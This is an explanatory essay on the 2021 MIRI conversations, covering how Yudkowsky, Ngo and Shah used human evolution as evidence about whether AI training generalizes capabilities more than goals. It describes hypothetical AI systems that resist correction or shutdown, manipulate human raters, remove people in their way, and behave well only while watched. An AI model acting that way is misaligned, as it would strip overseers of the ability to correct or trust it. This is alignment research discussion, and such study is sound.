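# Human evolution as evidence about machine learning in the 2021 MIRI conversations

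## The 2021 conversations and the argument from evolution

In the autumn of 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, invited other researchers to argue with its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, on the chat service Discord. Yudkowsky thought humanity was on course to build AI systems that would kill everyone, and that research on preventing this had made almost no progress. The other researchers took the danger seriously but thought humanity's chances were better.

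Much of the discussion was about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers want. Nobody had yet built the kind of AI that worried the speakers, so they often used human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection shaped the human brain by favoring reproductive success. Humans became able to fly to the Moon, though selection never favored that ability, and they are mostly uninterested in having as many descendants as possible. Yudkowsky took this as a warning about how engineers train neural networks, but several of the others thought he was reading too much into it.

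### Who spoke, and when

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, was the first to talk with Yudkowsky, in four logs that MIRI dates from 5 September to 4 October 2021. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, moderated. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI to transform the world gradually, joined on 14 September. The log "Yudkowsky and Christiano" begins with Yudkowsky typing live comments on Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Their debate continued in several more logs, the last of which, "Christiano and Yudkowsky", covers 19 October to 27 November. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who also ran an alignment newsletter, talked with Yudkowsky from 6 to 14 November. Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman, Jaan Tallinn and others also took part.

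Rob Bensinger edited the transcripts and posted them in order as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. The release had begun by 1 December 2021, the date on Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which is part of the series. The final log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), appeared on MIRI's blog on 2 March 2022, and around that date the main speakers invited public questions in a thread called *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. The editors only fixed typos and moved a few messages, so the chat is candid and sometimes hard to follow. Yudkowsky added a note to the first log, Ngo and Yudkowsky, admitting that he had come with points to make while Ngo had come with questions, so some of his own early replies look evasive.

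### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection works on a population of organisms. Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all modern AI, works on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes. Copying errors and the mixing of two parents' genes make individuals differ. | Weights. There is usually a single network, and each of its weights could be a little higher or lower. |
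| What gets scored | How well each individual's genes spread, through its own offspring and those of its relatives. | The network's output on a batch of examples. A formula, the loss, turns the errors into one number. |
| What changes | How common each gene is in the next generation. | Every weight, by a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss. |
| What stays | Genes whose carriers, or carriers' relatives, reproduced. | The adjusted weights, from which the next step starts. |

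Suppose a language model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.10. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 2.30. The training program calculates the slope of the loss for each weight and updates all the weights by the rule w ← w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the slopes and η for a small step size. If the model gives the word a probability of 0.20 after some steps, the loss has fallen to about 1.61.

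Natural selection and gradient descent are both kinds of hill-climbing. Each accumulates small changes that improve the current score, without foresight, and the argument from evolution relies on this similarity. One large difference is that an engineer writes down the loss before training starts, whereas nobody wrote down fitness, which biologists work out after the fact. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* bases its whole objection on this difference. Another is that selection reaches the brain only through the genome, whereas gradient descent sets a network's weights directly. The genome is too small to hold most of what an adult knows, so each child has to learn it again. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope stresses that ordinary AI training, unlike evolution, has no outer process that selects among learners that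 each start from scratch and take billions of learning steps of their own.

Yudkowsky calls the score in evolution inclusive genetic fitness, meaning how well an organism spreads copies of its genes, counting its effect on relatives who share them. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a later online debate, explains that relatives count because their genes overlap with the individual's own, more for close kin than for distant kin. William Hamilton worked out the arithmetic in 1964. Full sisters share on average half their genes by descent, so a bird that gives up one chick of her own to help her sister raise three extra loses 1 and gains 3 × ½ = 1.5. Genes that incline birds to help in this way can therefore spread. Biologists normally say "inclusive fitness", and a participant in the debate points out that "inclusive genetic fitness" is non-standard.

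The *training criterion* is whatever the process scores, which the speakers also call the outer objective or outer loss function. For a chess program that learns by playing, it might be games won. A *learned goal* is what the resulting organism or system itself pursues. An example is the human appetite for sweet and fatty food. Yudkowsky remarked to Shah that humans eat healthily in the ancestral environment (the conditions under which selection shaped them), where ice cream is not an option. In a supermarket, the same appetite serves health less well. To *generalize* is to keep working in situations unlike those met in training. Yudkowsky's example for Ngo was the language model Transformer-XL. As he recalled, its developers trained it to look back over about 380 tokens (short chunks of text) and found that it could handle about 4,000.

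### The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky did not set the argument out as a list. What he told Ngo and Shah comes to roughly this:

1. Natural selection optimized human ancestors very hard on one simple criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, in the ancestral environment.
2. Hill-climbing takes improvements in the order it comes across them. The result was a brain with many separate drives that happened to serve fitness in that environment, and no explicit desire for fitness itself.
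3. Human abilities went on working far outside that environment. People generalize, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "from the savannah to the vacuum".
4. Human drives did not go on serving fitness to the same extent.
5. In the human case, then, abilities generalized further than the match between learned goals and training criterion.
6. Gradient descent also hill-climbs on a criterion, and it resembles selection closely enough for the same thing to be likely.
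7. A sufficiently powerful AI that comes out of gradient descent will therefore, by default, act competently in situations unlike its training while pursuing goals that no longer fit what its makers trained it for.

Steps 1 to 5 describe a single historical case, and AI enters only at step 6. Yudkowsky knew that this step was open to challenge, and he granted to Ngo that gradient descent works very differently from a search over genes. He still held that optimizing hard on one thing produces things that correlate with it in context, rather than the thing itself. He told Shah that he expected corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets its makers correct it or shut it down, to fail in the same way. Engineers might instil it in weak systems on tasks where mistakes are harmless, then find that the systems' abilities carried over to dangerous tasks but their willingness to accept correction did not.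 Shah agreed that this could go wrong but doubted that it almost certainly would.

The comparison predates the conversations. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued to the economist Robin Hanson that humans design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues used human evolution to illustrate how a trained system might come to pursue an objective of its own.

Yudkowsky asked people not to present any of his replies as his main argument. On 6 November, Shah had emailed a draft summary for his newsletter that described the case Yudkowsky made to Ngo as Yudkowsky's main argument. Yudkowsky answered that he had fitted his replies to Ngo's questions and would have emphasized other points in response to other questions. He then added a request at the top of the first log that people write "Eliezer replied that" and avoid "Eliezer's main reply is". He explained that people get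 stuck in different places, and that what he says depends on where they are stuck.

The argument from evolution fits that description well. Yudkowsky first mentions it to Shah just after naming several fundamental problems, to stop anyone from thinking the list complete. In his closing follow-up, he presents it as one "basic large class of reasons" alongside another that doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution. The second is that people who rate an AI's behaviour make systematic mistakes, so an AI that learned exactly what produces their ratings would have reason to manipulate them.

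### Breadth, goals and speed

The speakers' account of human evolution contains claims about the breadth of human abilities, how fast those abilities arrived, and human goals. A passage from Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, quoted in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, covers all three in a few lines. According to the passage, farming began some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise and did not immediately break the link with fitness. Technology beyond anything in the ancestral environment, including contraception, then arrived "in one very fast burst". Although the three claims tend to appear together, they rest on different evidence and support different conclusions about AI.

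Selection for a few skills gave humans a broad range of others. Yudkowsky pointed out to Ngo that no ancestor gained fitness from a nuclear power plant; genes selected for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting rivals also let humans build reactors. If AI training works similarly, a laboratory that trains a system hard on one valuable task may also get abilities it didn't intend. That would undermine any plan that relies on an AI being brilliant at, say, engineering and incompetent at manipulating people. The comparison with evolution is not evidence about what goals the system would pursue with the extra abilities.

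The claim about goals is that humans do not pursue the criterion that shaped them. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* objects that human intelligence enormously increased fitness, so the outcome was very good by evolution's own measure. That is a fair point about outcomes so far, but population size cannot settle a claim about motives. A species can multiply without any of its members wanting to maximize their genes, and Yudkowsky was describing the absence of that desire to Shah. For AI, the claim about motives supports the conclusion that engineers cannot infer a system's goals from the criterion they trained it on, even when it scores well. Predicting disaster requires the further premise that the difference between the two will matter a great deal once the system is powerful. The size of the human population is evidence against Yudkowsky on that premise, at least up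 to now.

The claim about speed is that human abilities rose abruptly. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky says that above some level things go "whooosh humans-from-hominids style". According to *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, people who argue this way usually mean that evolution built a faster process inside humans, whose gains soon exceeded anything evolution could add, and that training would likewise create something inside an AI that improves faster than gradient descent can improve it. Such a jump is commonly called a "sharp left turn". Christiano replied that AI systems improve gradually on measurable tasks. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines his reason for discounting the human precedent, which is that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for the use of technology.

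How much warning developers get depends on how quickly AI capabilities rise. If the rise is abrupt, they would have little time to study moderately capable systems and notice that the goals had come out wrong. A slow rise would give them longer to find out, though they could still end up with broadly capable systems that have goals nobody intended.

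## From flint handaxes to nuclear power: Ngo and Yudkowsky on whether one skill brings others

Ngo opened his first conversation with Yudkowsky, on 5 September 2021, with a reason for optimism. He said that at some point AI systems will do most of the work of aligning later ones. He thought researchers could get that help from a system that understands the world better than people do but is much less "agentic". By agency he meant, roughly, having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods.

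The plan only works if a system can be excellent at research and poor at seizing power. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be strong enough for what he called a pivotal act, something that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He thought that, at best, the first developers would have between three months and two years to do it. His usual example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the kind of chip that AI runs on. He used this only to indicate how much power such an act takes, not as a plan. He wasn't interested in a system that was safe because it was weak, and gave Ngo the example of a rock, which is very safe but can't save the world.

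### Red cars and blue cars

If engineers train a system to drive using only red cars, it will also be able to drive blue ones. Steering, braking and judging distances don't depend on a car's color, so the patterns that gradient descent finds for red cars will be very close to the ones for blue cars. Yudkowsky allowed that engineers might try to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't prevent it from gaining the ability just by leaving blue cars out of the training.

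Yudkowsky thought that the first system gradient descent finds that can drive red cars will probably be able to drive blue cars too. Even if it has never driven a blue car, it could readily do so if something directed it to one. He didn't think a red-only driver was impossible. When Ngo summarized him as saying that an AI capable of very hard tasks "will need" a general and flexible kind of search, Yudkowsky objected that hardly anything is necessary across all possible designs.

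The comparison explains what Yudkowsky believed, but it isn't evidence that he was right. He and Ngo disagreed about whether designing molecules and manipulating people take the same skills, while everybody already knows that red and blue cars do. Yudkowsky said he had had little luck explaining to anyone what such tasks have in common, so he argued from bias instead. He said that people who don't know the shared machinery behind two abilities will imagine the abilities to be more separate than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance can also mislead in the opposite direction, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of the visual and auditory cortices would be quicker to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear. Without a measure of which bias is larger, these arguments support neither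 man's position.

Some evidence came from AI itself. In the 2008 debate, Hanson had expected an AI to need separate training in many specific domains. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, handled many kinds of text tasks with a fairly simple design. Yudkowsky said reality had turned out to be further from Hanson's position than his own position had been. Ngo accepted GPT-3 as evidence for Yudkowsky over Hanson, but also took it as some evidence against Yudkowsky, since it could do a fair amount of reasoning without being very agentic.

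### Deep and shallow patterns

Yudkowsky called GPT-3 "a complicated story". He thought it worked through the interaction of a huge number of memorized shallow patterns, which made it very unlike the way natural selection built humans. A shallow pattern covers a narrow range of cases, while a deep one is a method that keeps working far beyond them. For example, a child who has only memorized the times tables up to 12 can answer 12 × 12 but not 27 × 18. Long multiplication works for these and other numbers. Yudkowsky suggested testing which kind of pattern a system has learned by giving it an example slightly outside its training data and seeing if it fails.

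He then nearly predicted on this basis that GPT-4, which did not exist yet, might be able to multiply 27 by 18 but still fail to give the area of a rectangle 27 meters by 18. He held back because he had already seen from Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, that those two abilities are closely related.

On 8 September, Ngo asked why we should expect strong general systems to be common among the many possible systems that would score well on a loss function. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on how hard the training optimizes. Some problems are difficult because they contain many subproblems, he said, and it is easier to find a few deep patterns that fit together and carry over from one subproblem to the next than to solve each one separately. Many kinds of search will come across those patterns first.

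Yudkowsky worried most about the deep pattern he called consequentialism, by which he meant finding actions or plans that lead to a particular outcome across varied circumstances. He thought even a cat has some of it, because a cat catches mice in many different situations. Little of this is planning in the human sense. When a cat misses a mouse, many parts of its brain change slightly, and over time these changes make it a better hunter. Humans also search through imagined plans, which Yudkowsky gave as part of the reason humans, unlike cats, have spaceships.

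His point about subproblems does not depend on human evolution and would apply to any process that gradually improves a score, as long as the process can reach the deep patterns. Yudkowsky doubted that GPT-3's design could reach them. He suspected that adding more layers to it would not produce a true general intelligence, and that something built differently would become one first.

In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a document he shared on 25 September, Ngo rejected the sharp division and described a continuous spectrum from memorizing patterns to general intelligence. He argued that to memorize more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them abstractly and using some parts to infer others. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of that world. He thought this view fitted the success of deep learning better than Yudkowsky's did,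 but admitted that he had adopted it after the fact and had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared. Yudkowsky accepted the point about abstraction but denied that it guarantees GPT-like designs can keep deepening until they match humans. When the two returned to GPT-3 in a later session, Yudkowsky granted that its abilities were some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

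If the spectrum is continuous, systems partway along it should be able to do useful research before they are able to take over the world, which helps Ngo's plan. But as they improved, they would gradually lose the shallowness that makes them safe, and there would be no obvious point at which to stop improving them.

### Was human history a special case?

Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was unlike a human. He used this to argue that if natural selection and AI training differ systematically, traits that go together in humans need not go together in an AI.

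The first difference Ngo raised was the genetic bottleneck, which forces each child to relearn most of what its parents knew. Genes that encoded answers to particular problems would be of limited use, so selection favored genes that build a good learner, which can take on tasks that none of its ancestors faced. Ngo said that with a looser bottleneck, individual humans would have been significantly less capable of performing novel tasks, and Yudkowsky agreed. Ngo added that the bottleneck made humans more agentic than they would otherwise have been, which Yudkowsky called indisputable.

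Ngo then argued that humans evolved in an environment where they had to spend all day surviving and nobody rewarded them for mathematics. Yudkowsky continued to nod, as he put it. Ngo's written summary, three days later, added that human social life had rewarded people who sought power. On this account, humans want to take over the world mainly because it is similar to taking over a tribe, and an AI with a different history would not necessarily want to. Yudkowsky did not believe that resemblance to an evolved habit was the only reason, and Ngo said he didn't either. Yudkowsky replied that removing five causes of a disaster doesn't help much if two remain that are much harder to remove.

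Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, commented on the summary that differences between men and women might be relevant evidence. He presumably meant that if men seek power more than equally intelligent women do, the drive evolved separately and does not simply come with intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that men may seek power for "nonsmart reasons", but that men and women who are smart enough follow the same reasoning, and he gave the researcher Anna Salamon as an example. Examples like this are weak evidence for a claim about intelligence in general. His argument is stronger if power is useful for almost any ambitious aim, because a good enough reasoner could then see that it is useful without having an inherited desire for it.

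Ngo also pointed out that selection had done very little to optimize human brains for science. He concluded that it should be significantly easier to build an AI that does science at Einstein's level than one that is equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that this was literally true, but predicted that anyone who didn't know what the two abilities have in common would overestimate how much easier it is, and how far one can improve an AI's scientific ability without also making it good at taking over the world.

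In the September document, Ngo illustrated his point with an imaginary species that has only the general intelligence of chimpanzees but is as well adapted to abstract reasoning and technology as chimpanzees are to physical survival. He claimed that its members would be superhuman scientists. In his view, an AI trained only to answer questions would find it about as hard to act effectively in the world as chimpanzees would find it to learn science. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, doubted the parallel because she thought that predicting the world and influencing it probably share more subtasks than living among chimpanzees and doing science do. That seems right at least for people, since a system that can predict in detail how someone will react to a message already has much of what it needs to choose messages that manipulate them.

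Yudkowsky's example of abilities going together was the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann applied his intelligence to mathematics and engineering, but he also formed opinions about politics and helped develop the theory of utility functions, which represent an agent's preferences as numbers. He had the same inherited drives as everyone else, though, so we cannot tell from his example whether this breadth comes from intelligence or from those drives.

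Ngo also hoped to leave out some more specific traits. He imagined an AI that engineers train on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. If it ran for a month, it might lose track of what it was doing, because its training had never rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky replied with the Transformer-XL result, in which a network's attention span stretched to about ten times what it was trained on. He said that after seeing this, he would not be surprised by a factor of a hundred. Ngo would be a little surprised, though he assumed it would happen eventually.

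### How selection for outwitting rivals led to reactors

On 8 September, Ngo asked what separates an AI that plays chess at human level from one that could colonize galaxies. Yudkowsky said part of the answer is generality, which comes from being able to learn new domains. Humans have it even though natural selection never strongly favored the ability to breathe underwater or fly into space. He also saw little outward sign that selection had produced this generality by training humans on a much wider range of environments than chimpanzees. Humans still evolved on the savannah, with inclusive genetic fitness as the training criterion.

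Yudkowsky then described how it might have happened. Something made our ancestors more intelligent early on, possibly sexual selection for neatly chipped flint handaxes "or whatever". Brains eventually reached a point where scheming better than one's neighbors brought a large advantage, and from then on selection for fitness was in practice selection for outwitting other humans. Outwitting people is easier with a model of what they will think and do, so selection strongly favored the ability to model others. An ape that can model other apes can also model itself. Brains became reflective, meaning they could think about their own thinking, and he believed this contributed greatly to making human intelligence general.

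The criterion stays the same throughout this account. This matters for AI because engineers might train a system harder and harder on one fixed task and pass a similar turning point without anything in the task indicating it.

Yudkowsky gave no fossil or genetic evidence for the sequence, and he was openly vague about how it began. His account would lose little without the handaxes, but it depends on competition among creatures that are good at predicting one another. An AI that trains only on formal proofs faces no such competition. Training on human writing, or against copies of itself, would come closer. So even if the account is correct, it gives more reason to expect broad carryover of skills from some kinds of training than from others.

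Yudkowsky next considered whether an AI might design nanotechnology the way a beaver builds dams, using only specialized abilities. He noted that animals never do many things that would be useful to them. Iron claws would help a predator, for example, but no animal has evolved to search for ore, make charcoal and smelt iron. This suggests that specialized abilities are limited. But he immediately added that no animal plays chess either, and AI systems do, so the limits of animals are not a reliable guide to the limits of AI.

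Ngo's further reason for distrusting the animal comparison was that some things, such as a wheel that spins, are trivial for an engineer but very hard for evolution. A half-formed wheel is no use to an animal, so selection has no series of small improvements to follow, whereas an engineer can design the finished wheel. Ngo suggested that animals given a little help from humans might evolve in very different directions from animals left to themselves, and that humans could similarly fill in the gaps in a less general AI and achieve a good deal with it.

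Yudkowsky didn't dispute the example of the wheel. He asked whether anyone could make an AI that is good only at designing nanosystems and isn't also superhuman at understanding and manipulating people, and answered "Perhaps, but not by default". Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differs from protein folding, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had learned to predict without any general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought the answer might matter a lot. If the two problems were of the same kind, people could perhaps design nanotechnology safely with an AlphaFold 3, but he didn't believe they were. He still counted a narrow nanotechnology designer, assembled out of shallow patterns, among the more plausible of the miracles that might save humanity. AlphaFold 2 is a point in Ngo's favor. Yudkowsky had expected superintelligences to solve protein folding, and he admitted that he could not have predicted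 that a system less general than humans would do it by 2021.

Ngo then proposed a way to tell whether a narrow system would stay narrow by comparing the extra reward it would get from starting to model humans with the extra reward it would get from becoming better at nanoengineering. If better engineering would add more reward, gradient descent should mostly improve the engineering.

Yudkowsky answered that building nuclear reactors had never increased anyone's fitness, yet simple, local hill-climbing on chipping flint handaxes and Machiavellian scheming had produced the ability to build them. A skill can therefore emerge even when training gives no reward for it. If AI training works the same way, Ngo's comparison of rewards would give no warning of such skills.

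Earlier that day, Yudkowsky had corrected a point in Ngo's summary, which described a deep connection between solving intellectual problems and taking over the world. Yudkowsky commented that intellectual problems aren't special in this respect. He wrote that flint-chipping has the same link to world conquest by default, provided that one learns it "in a very general way". A machine could learn to chip flint and nothing else, so the argument needs a reason to expect the learning to be general. Ngo thought that humans had such a reason but that AI systems lack it.

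### The genetic bottleneck in numbers

Ngo replied that the step from handaxes to nuclear power holds "only in the specific case" where each generation has to keep learning new goals. Yudkowsky wrote "Huh???", and Soares explained that Ngo seemed to be describing a consequence of the genetic bottleneck. Ngo confirmed this, but he thought they might have discussed it already and suggested moving on, and Yudkowsky never gave a direct answer.

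Rough arithmetic shows how tight the bottleneck is. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which its cells signal to one another. Even if the genome described only the brain, it would have one bit for about every 17,000 synapses.

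GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 350 gigabytes.

| | Human brain | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | about 100 trillion synapses | 175 billion weights |
| What the optimizing process changes | genes, at most 6 billion bits | the weights themselves, 2.8 trillion bits |
| Bits per connection | about 0.00006 | 16 |
| What carries over | the genes, after which each child learns afresh | every weight, from one training step to the next |

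If GPT-3 were limited to the human ratio, its makers could carry over only about 10 million bits, or 1.3 megabytes, and would have to train everything else again from there. They would soon care a great deal about finding starting points from which a network learns quickly. Ordinary training doesn't create this pressure, because each step can use whatever the previous one stored in the weights.

This supports Ngo's claim that selection had a reason to favor general learners, one that doesn't apply to gradient descent. The ratio doesn't measure how much human knowledge is inborn, because a short set of genetic instructions can produce intricate wiring when repeated, and nobody knows how much knowledge a synapse holds. Storage space may not even be the main limit, since much of human DNA has no known function. It probably matters more that what parents learn doesn't change the DNA they pass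 on, and that genes affect a brain only indirectly, by influencing how it grows. Genes can make a baby interested in faces, but it is hard to see how they could encode long division. The bottleneck still allows some complicated inborn skills, such as a deer's ability to walk soon after birth, but it mainly prevents genes from keeping up with skills that change quickly.

The arithmetic also doesn't justify the word "only" in Ngo's reply, because a network with plenty of room to memorize may still learn a general method. Imagine a network of ten on-off switches. A general method requires three of them to be in particular positions and leaves seven free, so 2⁷ = 128 settings implement it. A memorized solution to the same problem requires eight to be in particular positions, so only four settings implement it. A random search would find the general method 32 times as often. Gradient descent is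 not a random search, and memorizing may be easier to reach by small steps, so the example proves nothing about real networks, but it shows how a general solution can have an advantage without a bottleneck. Ngo's own spectrum allows for something similar, because on that view a system that memorizes enough patterns has to start understanding them.

Yudkowsky conceded much of the objection without accepting the "only". Just before the break on 5 September, he said that skill at theorem-proving would plausibly spread to taking over the world relatively slowly. He expected this especially of designs that stuck to memorizing patterns, left the searching to a separate component, and had nothing like the genetic bottleneck, which he said Ngo had "validly pointed out" as a reason why humans generalize. He thought the spread would be a much bigger problem with profitable tasks, and with every task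 he could think of that would save the world. In November, in Shah and Yudkowsky, he remarked in passing that gradient descent "does more brute memorization and less Occam bias than natural selection" (Occam bias is a preference for simple solutions). By his account, then, natural selection pushed harder towards general methods than gradient descent does.

He kept the argument about subproblems. If a task is hard enough, patterns that carry over to other tasks may still be the easiest way to do it, whether or not anything has to pass through a genome. The handaxes add a real case where selection for a few skills produced a very wide range of others. But that case also involved a bottleneck and clever rivals, and we cannot tell from one case which features were necessary. It is good evidence that training can produce abilities nobody rewarded, but much weaker evidence that gradient descent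 will do so by default.

### How far Ngo moved

By the end of his September document, Ngo rated the risk from AI higher than he had before the debate, although he had found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected. He changed his mind because of politics. He had listed measures that governments might take, such as a joint project between the United States and China, and he now thought they needed too much competent effort to justify his earlier optimism.

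In a comment of 12 November, which Bensinger placed at the end of *Shah and Yudkowsky*, Ngo wrote that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of the arguments about how hard it is to coordinate. He didn't find Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but he didn't think they could support as much as Yudkowsky based on them.

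## Moon rockets and inclusive genetic fitness: Shah and Yudkowsky on whether goals carry over as far as abilities

Ngo had doubted that AI training would produce abilities as broad as human ones, but Shah mostly accepted that it would. In the draft newsletter at the start of *Shah and Yudkowsky*, he expressed "violent agreement" that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning and that people will end up building AI systems that make such plans. However, he thought this reasoning was scary only if it served a bad goal, and he saw a real chance that it would serve a good enough one without much effort from researchers. So he and Yudkowsky spent much of November on the part of the comparison with evolution that concerns goals.

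### "Could go wrong" and "almost certainly goes wrong"

On 6 November, Shah asked for a concrete story of how an AI comes to kill everyone. Yudkowsky imagined DeepMind scaling up MuZero, its program that learns to play games, and training it on every video game, on predicting text and images, on puzzles and on simple robot tasks. At some point the system works out that people affect its results and starts planning to influence them. Yudkowsky thought this would follow directly from learning to play Super Mario Brothers, where the system has to understand the Goombas, small creatures that get in Mario's way. Shah expected this to happen eventually, but not so quickly.

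Yudkowsky then named some fundamental problems. One was that engineers can't ask an AI for a billion nanosystem designs and mark the lethal ones as bad, because the first lethal one would leave nobody alive to mark it. Another was the gap between fitness and what humans want. Shah accepted that an AI's goals could go wrong in this way, but not that they almost certainly would.

He proposed a training scheme to make the question more definite. An AI that isn't yet clever enough to manipulate anyone sees emails and tweets that a user might have received and writes replies. The user rates the replies, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. The question was then whether the AI's good behavior would hold up if a much stronger version had to design nanosystems. Shah couldn't prove that the scheme was unsafe, but he didn't strongly believe that it was safe either.

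Yudkowsky answered that the tasks that could save the world differ from emails in ways that can't be learned from emails. Even the AI's own thoughts would be unfamiliar, and whatever gradient descent had found to keep a weak system's thoughts obedient would never have had to work on a strong system's.

Shah replied with Yudkowsky's own example of the cars, saying that Yudkowsky would rightly reject the claim that training a robot only on blue cars ensures that it drives red ones badly. If abilities can survive a change of conditions, such a change alone doesn't show that good behavior will break down. Yudkowsky agreed that things can generalize, as humans had, but his prediction was narrower: "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail". Shah said he wasn't clear on why Yudkowsky expected this so strongly.

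Yudkowsky's answer drew mostly on MIRI's own research. He called corrigibility "anti-natural" and reminded Shah of an example that Soares had given Ngo. Suppose a planner has to get a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it. The reasoning it uses to find a clear path for the beam also gives it a reason to stop people from filling the room with fog. An AI with almost any aim has a similar reason to stop people from interfering with it. MIRI researchers and visitors to their workshops had tried and failed to write down preferences for an AI that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to make them do so.

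This is a reason to worry about corrigibility in particular, but it is little evidence about whether other goals would carry over. The failure of a few dozen people to find a formula is also only modest evidence about what gradient descent can find. Shah later said he didn't really believe a powerful AI must be coherent in the way that would stop corrigibility from working.

Shah's counterexample that evening was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a design in which the AI starts out unsure what people want and learns it by watching and asking. Yudkowsky replied that such a system isn't corrigible, because it stops accepting correction once it is confident. This would do no harm if the system had learned the right thing, but he knew of no method that would ensure that. While it is weak, it might pull someone back from a cliff edge, which looks like kindness, and later find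 options that it values far more than any human life. Soares explained that people need corrigibility to survive the mistakes they will probably make in their first attempt. Shah realized that he had been using the word differently, to mean a system that works out what people want. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had yet explained why an AI would or wouldn't end up wanting what people want.

### Soares on why skills have the advantage

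The next morning, Shah asked in writing why it was so unlikely that an AI's goals would generalize correctly along with its abilities.

Soares answered that every problem an AI faces contains the patterns of thought that are useful across domains. These patterns have simple mathematical descriptions, and training is "more-or-less banging the AI over the head" with them every day. He said human values, by contrast, aren't contained in the problems, no simple rule defines their boundaries, and training affects them much less directly. For example, a system that learns chess, protein design and factory scheduling will lose points in all three if it fails to think ahead, but it won't lose points in any of them for not caring about honesty.

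Yudkowsky gave a fuller version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* the following year, which Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). When a system has a false belief, "reality hits back", because the belief leads to wrong predictions and gradient descent corrects them. But if a system has a goal that fits the training criterion in every training case and differs from it elsewhere, nothing goes wrong during training, so gradient descent has nothing to correct. Byrnes applies this to human history. The scientific method worked in seventeenth-century physics and still works in modern biotechnology because experiments show people when their beliefs are mistaken, but experiments don't show them when they have started to want the wrong things.

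This argument doesn't depend on the human case, so it is more useful against Shah than another appeal to evolution would have been. Readers can check its explanation of the asymmetry against how engineers train a particular system.

Shah thought language models gave reason to doubt this. He said that a lot of human values are latent in internet text, and that when people rate an AI's answers, the training isn't very far removed from values. He seems right about the first point. A program can hardly predict how a quarrel will continue, or explain why an apology failed, without some grasp of what people care about. But training on the same text also rewards it for predicting what swindlers will say. Learning to predict text gives a system knowledge of human values, but something else has to make those values its goals. A few days later, Shah said he hoped that an advanced AI would already know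 our concepts and gradient descent would only have to connect them to its goals.

Others have since argued that goals carry over further than abilities. Byrnes attributes this view to Pope and to Beren Millidge, another researcher, and gives the example that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but does have an opinion about making one. People can usually judge an outcome long before they can bring it about, so an AI that had taken on their preferences would have guidance well beyond its current abilities. Byrnes worries that the AI might not have taken them on firmly enough. A preference that held up on familiar questions might not last once the AI had changed its whole way of thinking about the world.

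### Which goal, and how did it get there?

When they resumed on 13 November, Yudkowsky said that a scaled-up MuZero would remove humans for the same reason it stomps on a Goomba, which is that they are in the way of some goal it has. Training might add patches that stop it from stomping on things in weak environments, and he said the question was how those patches would fail. Shah agreed, assuming the system had a misaligned goal, but he wanted to know which goal and how this training would have produced it.

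Yudkowsky could describe the learned goal only abstractly, as something that coincided "okayish" with a good score under the conditions of training. He thought that someone of his own intelligence who had never seen a human would find it very hard to work out from "inclusive genetic fitness" what humans would be like. Shah agreed, and also agreed that the lack of a concrete story doesn't make anyone safe. Yudkowsky offered to invent some "weird false specifics", but Shah doubted that these would change his mind. Yudkowsky had some hope of getting real specifics from Redwood Research, a laboratory that was trying to teach a model to recognize nonviolent text. With luck, it might discover what the model had learned instead of "nonviolence".

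Later that day, Yudkowsky imagined a future GPT trained to predict text so well that it had to do science internally to predict what scientists would write. It might pursue prediction the way humans pursue fitness, through 66 little goals, or "shards", that added up to good prediction in the training environment. As the system grew, the shards might merge into a single goal other than prediction, which it could best achieve by transforming the universe. It would keep making good predictions as long as it expected someone to check them.

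Human evolution gives some support to the first half of this story, because people have many separate drives. The second half has no clear human precedent, since those drives still compete and few people have reduced them to one aim for the whole universe.

Shah also noted that human scientists want to make good predictions but don't try to take over the world to do the best possible science. Yudkowsky gave several answers that he called dumb, including that most people aren't smart enough to have the option. Shah's point was that scientists make predictions to serve some further goal, so one can't tell whether a system that reasons towards predictions is dangerous without knowing what the predictions are for.

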